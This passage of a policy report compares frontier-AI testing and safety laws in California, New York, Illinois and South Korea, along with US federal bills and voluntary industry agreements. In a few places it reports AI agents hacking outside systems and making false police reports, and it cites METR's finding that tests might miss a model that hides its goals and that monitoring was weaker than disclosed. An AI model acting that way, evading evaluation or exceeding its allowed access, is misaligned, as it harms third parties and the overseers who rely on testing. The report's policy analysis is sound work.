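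Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair-competition law instead. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Such incidents are far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophe.

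There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the state can't test models and much of what it receives is secret. An investigation uncovered the 80 incidents, which suggests that the general powers of the attorney general have so far revealed more than the Act's reporting system.

The Carnegie Endowment's study is more positive. It sees SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and a "critical first step". But it also concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must make sure that it hears about serious incidents. The state has started to hire people with relevant knowledge, including one of the study's writers, who now works at the Office of Emergency Services. (Another now works at Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI.)

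### What an outsider can confirm

A review that METR published on 20 October 2026 shows how much an outside expert can learn from a developer's own evidence. METR examined the part of Anthropic's risk report where Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm because of misalignment (goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend) was low. METR also examined some material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

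METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

An outside reader can check whether a developer's conclusion follows from its evidence and compare that evidence with what is known about the model's abilities. It is much harder to confirm that the tests would have caught a model that was hiding something. If the conclusion relies on the model's limited abilities, it also may not hold for a more capable successor.

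Some examples in the withheld material also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the redacted report would have formed too favourable an impression, even if every sentence in it was true. SB 53 allows such redactions and requires only summaries of test results, so its transparency reports can mislead readers in the same way.

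### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original bill required a third party to review each developer's safety plan. The final version is much closer to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents.

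New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of identifying it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, while California allows 15 days. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, private individuals can't sue under the Act.

New York is also creating an office to run the law within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. The department may therefore be able to demand more detailed disclosures without new legislation. That could make New York's law stronger than California's in practice, but it depends on rules that the office has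 not yet applied to anyone.

### Illinois and the outside audit

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Some of the act's duties start on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

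The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which should make it harder for a company to publish a framework and then ignore it. The audit isn't the same as an independent test of the model, because a company could pass by following a weak framework.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but the Carnegie Endowment's study names only New York and Illinois as states that California's law has inspired. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market. Developers are unlikely to build separate models for the rest of the country, so the laws affect how they prepare releases nationwide.

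### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act has separate rules for "high-performance" systems and for "high-impact" systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as health care. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that a system can fall into both categories.

Article 32 contains the duties for high-performance AI. The government's enforcement decree sets the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's. The developer of a system above that threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then report these measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act.

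The ministry can order a company to correct a violation and fine it for disobeying the order or refusing an inspection, according to Cooley (2026). The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a company that can afford a training run of this size, the order and the publicity would matter far more than the fine.

The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The US government's International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is also generally deferring investigations, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. A critic writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

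The ministry says companies need time and support to prepare, and it has set up a help desk and published guidelines. That is a good argument for the thousands of smaller firms that the rest of the Act covers, but it is less convincing for the few developers whose models are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, most of which already have to do similar work for California or the EU. The delay also means the Act's first year provides almost no evidence of whether developers comply with Article 32.

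South Korea's Act provides for an AI Safety Research Institute whose tasks include evaluation. The country therefore has a public body that could check developers' reports, while California does not.

### The attempt to override state laws

Congress could override the California and New York laws, because federal law prevails over conflicting state law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the ban, according to his office, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from a budget bill.

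In December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump tried another approach and signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, according to the National Law Review. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the president still needs a judge to strike it down or Congress to pass a statute.

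The usual argument for a single federal law, that companies can't easily follow 50 different sets of rules, is weak against these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised and as forming a de facto national standard. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of its own.

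Supporters of stricter regulation worry instead that Congress might adopt something like SB 53 and forbid states to go further. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that transparency alone is not enough. The Hugging Face attack strengthened that argument, because a national version of SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report it either.

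By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden the state laws. The political pressure to do so had eased, and none of the three main federal bills on frontier AI would override stronger state rules, according to Transformer.

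## Bills in the US Congress that would require government testing

Members of Congress have proposed at least six bills or drafts on testing frontier models since September 2025, but none has become law. The mildest would give CAISI a legal basis and a slightly bigger budget, while the strictest would stop a company from releasing an advanced model without federal approval. Depending on the proposal, the Energy Department, a new office in the Commerce Department or private companies with a government licence would do the testing.

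### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme and require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part. The department could ask for a model's weights, code and training data. The tests would be classified, and the red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers.

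No one could release such a model, including as open weights, without taking part. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes that as enough to hurt even the largest companies. Over a year, the minimum would come to $365 million, or about 1.8% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

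A developer would not have to pass the tests. The department would send it a report on the model's risks and recommend ways to contain them, but the developer could then release the model anyway, with no waiting period. The bill would therefore give government testers compulsory access to models, which neither CAISI nor the British institute has, but would not require developers to get a licence.

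The sponsors meant the programme to be temporary, and it would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing. The department would also have to draw up options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

Some of the definitions are too loose for a permanent system. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a model "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover an ordinary software bug. This broad definition does little harm while the department is only collecting data, but it would matter a great deal if Congress later made licensing depend on it.

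In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside systems, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote but did not get a date for one. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### The Great American AI Act and its offshoots

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and risk reports, and to hire an "independent verification organization" to audit them. These auditors would be private bodies licensed by CAISI.

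The draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and authorised $100 million a year for it, compared with about $15 million in 2026. Developers would not have had to follow their auditor's recommendations. But if an auditor found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the plan.

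The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI for three years, which most Democrats would not accept. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, would write CAISI's existing work into law and authorise $20 million for it. Some members wanted more, but a House rule on spending stopped them from offering amendments. The bill would also order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more authority. Testing would remain voluntary, so the bill contains no trigger for mandatory testing and no penalty for developers.

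### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developers, each with the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
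- **Large frontier developers** also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
- **Very large frontier developers** have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion. They must hire a licensed verifier to assess their safeguards continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time.

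Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. The government would have 180 days to write the detailed rules, and the first frameworks and audits would be due a year after the bill became law.

The verifier would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tells it to consider the probability and size of both. Taken literally, that means comparing

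expected benefits with (probability of catastrophe × damage).

A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion. Many people would not accept that risk, and nobody can yet estimate such a probability reliably. A verifier would probably judge instead whether the developer had followed good practice.

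A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. A final order would require written findings, and each renewal would require new ones. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

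The federal government could use no other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have prevented the June order against Anthropic, although the Commerce Department could reply that its concern was foreign military intelligence.

The bill fills one gap in California's law by making loss of control a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack if its models were above the compute threshold. But the regulator could raise that threshold and not lower it, which is a serious flaw because most of 2026's Claude models reportedly fell below it.

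Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have barred states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It keeps the private verifiers and the power to block dangerous models, and still sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not formally backed the bill.

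### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would assess the model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

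The SAFE AI Act would go further in most respects. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or let their own staff use them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also promise civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

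Two other provisions have no equivalent in the earlier bills. The first would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could presumably sue. The second would let CAISI require a given level of human oversight and make developers set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model, which might mean computing power. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

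The secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards. But by the British institute's February 2026 estimate, the length of hacking task that a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. Over 18 months that is

2^(18 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 14 times.

Standards written at the start of that period could be badly out of date by the end of it.

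| Proposal | Who or what is covered | Who tests or audits | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | The developer's refusal to take part |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Licensed private auditors | A court, at an attorney general's request |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Volunteers | CAISI | Nothing |
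| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for big spenders | Licensed private verifiers | A temporary emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verifiers | Lack of approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Failure to meet federal standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary |

Other bills deal with dangerous models in different ways. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want AI systems to have a "kill switch" that a person can activate, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence.

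### Approval before release, or reports and audits

The case for requiring approval before release is that some mistakes can't be undone. Nobody can recall open weights, and a closed model can do a lot of damage in the days before its developer notices a problem. Regulators already approve aircraft designs, new drugs and nuclear reactors before anyone uses them. If a company's own framework is weak, an audit of whether the company followed it would not stop a dangerous release.

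The main difficulty is that the regulator would need to know how to tell whether a model is safe. Aircraft inspectors work from long experience of why aircraft crash, but AI testers have much less experience to draw on and can miss dangerous abilities. An approval based on poor tests might reassure the public more than it should.

CAISI's capacity is another problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed approval system, points out that such a requirement would achieve little unless CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If it fell behind, it would have to approve models without proper review or delay harmless ones.

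A well-funded agency with its tests ready could probably examine a few frontier models a year without delaying any launch by more than a few weeks, so delay need not be a decisive objection to required testing. The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability in four days, although it had spent five months building the test. Deciding what result should block a release is harder, and neither the Energy Department nor CAISI has published a standard for that.

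Emergency powers, as in the FRONTIER Act, avoid some of these problems because officials would only have to show that a particular model is about to be dangerous, not certify that every model is safe. The Center for American Progress supports a temporary power of this kind, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. But someone has to spot the danger first, so the power's effectiveness depends on the quality of testing. Combining it with the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's compulsory access seems the most sensible first step, because the government would get evidence about every frontier model without having to set a pass mark.

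### A new regulator or an existing agency

The Energy Department has supercomputers, classified facilities and nuclear weapons experts. CAISI has less money but more experience testing chatbots, and developers already work with it. MONITOR, SAFE AI and the revised FRONTIER Act would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, Defense or State Department. They worry that Commerce's main mission, economic growth, could conflict with safety. Commerce does promote the same companies it would regulate. But moving the office would not remove political pressure. The White House replaced CAISI's director after four days in April, and it could do the same at the Energy Department.

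Legal protection for the regulator's head, staff and budget would help more than moving the regulator to another department. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is weak on this point because it puts an under secretary in charge of the system but lets the Commerce Secretary choose that person without a Senate vote. An essay on the forum LessWrong made a related complaint in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

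### Public testers or licensed private ones

Supporters of private verifiers argue that the tests these laws need don't exist yet, and that competing organisations would invent them faster than one government office. Andrew Freedman is a co-founder of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea. In an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, he argued that fixed rules can't keep up with AI, but that verifiers competing for business can if they are held accountable for what happens in practice. Private bodies can also pay higher salaries than the civil service.

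The market for private verifiers would probably be small. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. A verifier that lost one of five customers could lose a fifth of the market, which would give it a strong reason to avoid upsetting any developer.

To address this risk, the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their sources of funding. Congress's auditors would report on the verifiers' independence every year. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This rule gives verifiers a reason to put problems in writing, but it takes effect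 only after something has gone wrong, and by then the damage could be severe.

The government has to run any tests that involve nuclear secrets. Government testers also seem better suited to measuring dangerous abilities, while private auditors seem better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, so developers may have to do this before Congress acts. Because the deadline comes from the executive branch, it doesn't give auditors the access or independence that a statute could guarantee.

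### The prior restraint objection

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law that requires approval before release could be unconstitutional.

The best-known precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who as a graduate student in the 1990s wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The government told him he needed an arms-export licence. A federal district court agreed with him that source code is speech. An appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. The Supreme Court never took up the case, so the question is still open.

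Mark and Scher, in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms researchers write and the text people produce with a model, but not the model's weights. Weights are billions of numbers that determine what a machine calculates, and no one reads them to learn what their author thinks. An opponent could reply that restricting a chatbot also restricts what its users can write and read.

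Even if the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher expect an approval system to survive as an "administrative prior restraint", a licensing procedure with safeguards for the applicant. They contrast this with a law making AI research secret, which courts would presume unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models, so their forecast is not neutral, but the distinction they draw is well established.

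In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a licensing body must decide quickly, that courts must be able to review its decision promptly, and that the censor must bear the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come fairly close to meeting these requirements, since they have time limits and hearings and put the burden of proof on the secretary. An approval system without a deadline would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

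The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly demand changes to what a model will say about politics as a condition of release. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the regulator to listed dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and by requiring it to publish its reasons.

A new statute could at least give agencies the legal authority they need. Under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that existing laws would not support an approval system for AI. They also warn that the normal process for writing regulations may be too slow to keep up with AI.

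### Whether the rules favour large companies

Large developers can handle legal work, audits and a month's delay more easily than start-ups can, and may even welcome rules that keep smaller competitors out. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, replied that it covers only a "handful" of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is a good answer for his bill, since its framework and audit duties apply only once a company has spent $1 billion on AI.

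The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no exemption for small firms. It covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a model above the threshold, so a ten-person company that adapted a large open-weight model for sale could face a fine of $1 million a day. Exempting modifications that don't add dangerous abilities would fix most of this problem.

Size thresholds can also exempt dangerous developers. A company that had spent $20 billion on AI over three years but earned only $4 billion would not need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. A threshold based on spending alone would be better, because revenue reflects a model's sales rather than its capabilities.

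Large companies can also influence the rules directly. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already is.

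### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

The bills had little chance of passing before the elections. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would not act before it left for a six-week recess.

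Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, so Johnson will no longer decide what the House votes on. Any bill that has not passed by then expires with the old Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu has also asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI.

The new majority still needs Republican votes, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump wrote in September that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". But his administration has reviewed models before release, taken two off the market and set a deadline for outside audits, so he may object less to government control of AI than to Congress deciding how he uses it. He is probably more likely to sign a bill with audits and emergency powers than one with compulsory approval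 or limits on how fast models can improve. Maloy, who supports the SAFE AI Act, is the only Republican behind any of the three newest bills.

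## How the regimes compare and how mandatory and voluntary testing affect each other

| Case | Trigger | Who tests | Risks | Access | Results published? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises (2023–24) | A major new model | Developer and outside red-teamers | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, bias and others | Whatever the company allows | Partly, by the company | Company applies its own framework |
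| China's assessments (2023) | A public service that could shape opinion | Developer or a hired agency | Political content, discrimination, violations of rights | Model's answers and training data | No, only a list of filed services | Officials may refuse the filing |
| US Order 14110 (2023–25) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Developer | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence over events, self-replication | Written reports | No | Developer reports it |
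| UK AISI (2023) | Developer's consent | UK AISI | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, loss of control | Often before release, sometimes without safeguards | Often, in detail | Advice to the developer, warnings to ministers |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; AI Office may test | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Up to the weights, on demand | None by the Commission so far | Restriction, recall or fines |
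| CAISI agreements (2024) | Developer's consent | CAISI | Mainly cyberattacks, biology, chemistry | Before and after release | Since June 2026, American models only as comparisons | Non-binding advice |
| Bills in Congress (2025–26) | Mostly 10²⁶ operations or the developer's size | Government or licensed private bodies | Mostly catastrophic risks | From voluntary testing to weights and code | Varies | From nothing to a blocked release |
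| State laws and South Korea (2026) | 10²⁶ operations; California also uses revenue | Developer | Catastrophic harm, loss of control | Written reports; South Korea can inspect | Summaries in the US states | Developer applies its own framework |
| US Order 14409 (2026) | Classified cyber threshold | NSA and other agencies | Cyberattacks | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | No | Persuasion |
| US export-control order (2026) | Officials' view of a security risk | Amazon's researchers, then US agencies | Cyberattacks, foreign military use | Undisclosed before the ban; CAISI later retested the safeguards | No | Licence requirement, which led to a shutdown |

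### Who tests and who decides

Most binding rules leave the testing to the developer. The most demanding government tests, such as the British institute's Zero Energy exercise, have mostly depended on the developer's consent. The main exception is open-weight models, which CAISI can download and run without the developer's consent, though only after release. The European Commission could also test models without consent, since it can demand their weights, but it has not announced a test of its own.

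Legislators can more easily require companies to test their models than specify the tests themselves when they don't know which tests will still be useful next year. They also have few experts to call on. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was "playing catch-up" (CNAS, 2025).

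The experts governments employ often work in a different body from the officials with legal power. UK AISI and CAISI have skilled testers but can't compel anyone. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau could block foreigners' access to a model but left the analysis to CAISI. Transformer describes the decision on Anthropic's models as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Both later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

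The NSA has expertise and a formal role under Executive Order 14409, but the order gives it no power to stop a release. Its role also overlaps with CAISI's. According to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Gizmodo, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

A tester without legal power can still have influence. Transformer points out that UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, became the institute's interim director in 2025. These ties help the institute's findings reach ministers, but they don't oblige an American developer to act on those findings.

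Officials also tend to have few options between giving advice and stopping a model altogether. Rasser argued after the June 2026 shutdown that the United States needed a step in between. The EU's AI Act provides several such steps, including requests to reduce a risk or restrict a model, but the Commission has so far only asked questions.

### Promises that came before duties

Voluntary and mandatory measures have often followed each other closely, but the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models, and three months later President Biden ordered companies to report such tests. The promises and the order covered several of the same risks, including cyberattacks and self-replication.

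But the same administration had asked for the promises, and their text anticipated regulation on the same issues, so the promises and the order look like two steps of one policy. The promises may have made the order easier to write, but there is no evidence that Biden needed them to issue it. In Britain, the understanding reached at Bletchley that November had not led to a testing law three years later.

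A newer case began on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
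2. A company team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and hears from the company's teams and the auditors.

The accord creates no legal requirement, though it states that putting the measures into law may eventually make sense. Ten days after the signing, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. The task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

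The auditor deadline clearly builds on the accord's third layer, so in this case the promise shaped the later demand. Incident reporting is not one of the four layers, so the year's hacking incidents seem a more likely cause of that demand. Neither demand is based on a new statute.

The accord could also substitute for a legal duty. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards.

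### Agreements that outlived a duty

Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024, while Biden's reporting duty was in force. Trump ended the duty in January 2025, but the agreements continued. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described them in May 2026 as "ongoing" and said they now reflected updated memoranda. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI's main work stayed largely the same after its renaming, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had presented the new name as a move away from regulation.

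The agreements' survival shows that the two companies would keep cooperating without a federal reporting duty, but they might not have signed in 2024 if the duty had never existed. They may have expected further regulation and wanted a good relationship with the people likely to write it.

The agreements also did not replace what the revocation removed, because when one company consents to testing, officials still learn nothing about competitors that have not signed.

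### Cooperation under threat

Anthropic's case is the clearest evidence that fear of a harsher measure affects cooperation, because the government put the threat in writing. When Lutnick lifted the export controls on 30 June 2026, he reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its new commitments on sharing models and information. The threat very probably explains some of the new terms, but it did not start the cooperation, because Anthropic had let the government test its models since 2024.

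OpenAI's case is less clear. Two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, it agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and its explanation suggests it expected a longer delay if it refused. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the shutdown. OpenAI and the administration also considered the model "on par" with Mythos, as Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The government therefore had a security reason for its request, regardless of what had happened to Anthropic.

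OpenAI would probably have let officials test GPT-5.6 anyway, but it seems less likely to have accepted limits on its customers. Sam Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". According to a CNBC report relayed in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the government's role grew again in July, and companies would need its explicit approval for their lists of early partners. A White House official still called participation voluntary.

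CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI also look like a response to pressure. CAISI announced them in May 2026, a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-release clearance of models. The companies can hardly have negotiated three agreements in a day, so the reports did not prompt them, but the companies may have heard about the plans earlier. There is no public evidence that they did.

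Pressure from one government can also reduce testing by another, as when Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from UK AISI in September after a request from the White House.

### Promises written into law

Companies' safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish one. By the end of 2025, the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all called for them.

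There is fairly good evidence that the voluntary commitments influenced the laws, because the laws borrowed a specific kind of document that companies had already developed. But the commitments explain the form of the laws better than the decision to legislate. California's legislature passed the stricter SB 1047 three months after Seoul, without waiting to see how the commitments worked out.

The borrowed format also left companies much of their old freedom. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that SB 53 covers reporting but gives the state no authority over deployment. If a company's framework includes its Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model, California can seek a penalty for breaking it but can't stop the release.

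SB 53 also lets companies weaken the promises in their frameworks, as long as they publish their reasons. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development in February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect. Legislators who want to preserve a particular promise have to write it into the statute.

### Whether voluntary access speeds up or delays legislation

No study seems to measure how mandatory and voluntary testing affect each other, so the argument depends on plausible mechanisms and a few countries' experience. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that practical experience will show where governments need common methods, which is a reason to expect voluntary testing to help mandatory testing. If testing institutes agree on the steps for an evaluation and their governments then require those steps at home, a voluntary practice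 becomes a binding standard.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes a related "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. Voluntary access could provide some of the missing evidence while legislators decide what to do.

A company that cooperates voluntarily can argue that legislation is unnecessary, and a government may hesitate to upset companies whose goodwill it needs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges that developers often report to government institutes voluntarily, but still recommends a treaty. Company promises also raise a problem of evidence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* objects that the companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. That criticism applies much less to tests that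 UK AISI runs itself.

There is some evidence that voluntary access delays legislation. Britain and the US federal government have had the best voluntary access to frontier models, and neither had passed a law on testing them by early December 2026. California and the EU legislated with much less access. But these four governments have very different politics. The EU's Act also took effect in the same month as CAISI's first agreements, so those agreements can't have influenced it much. South Korea has both a public testing institute and a law.

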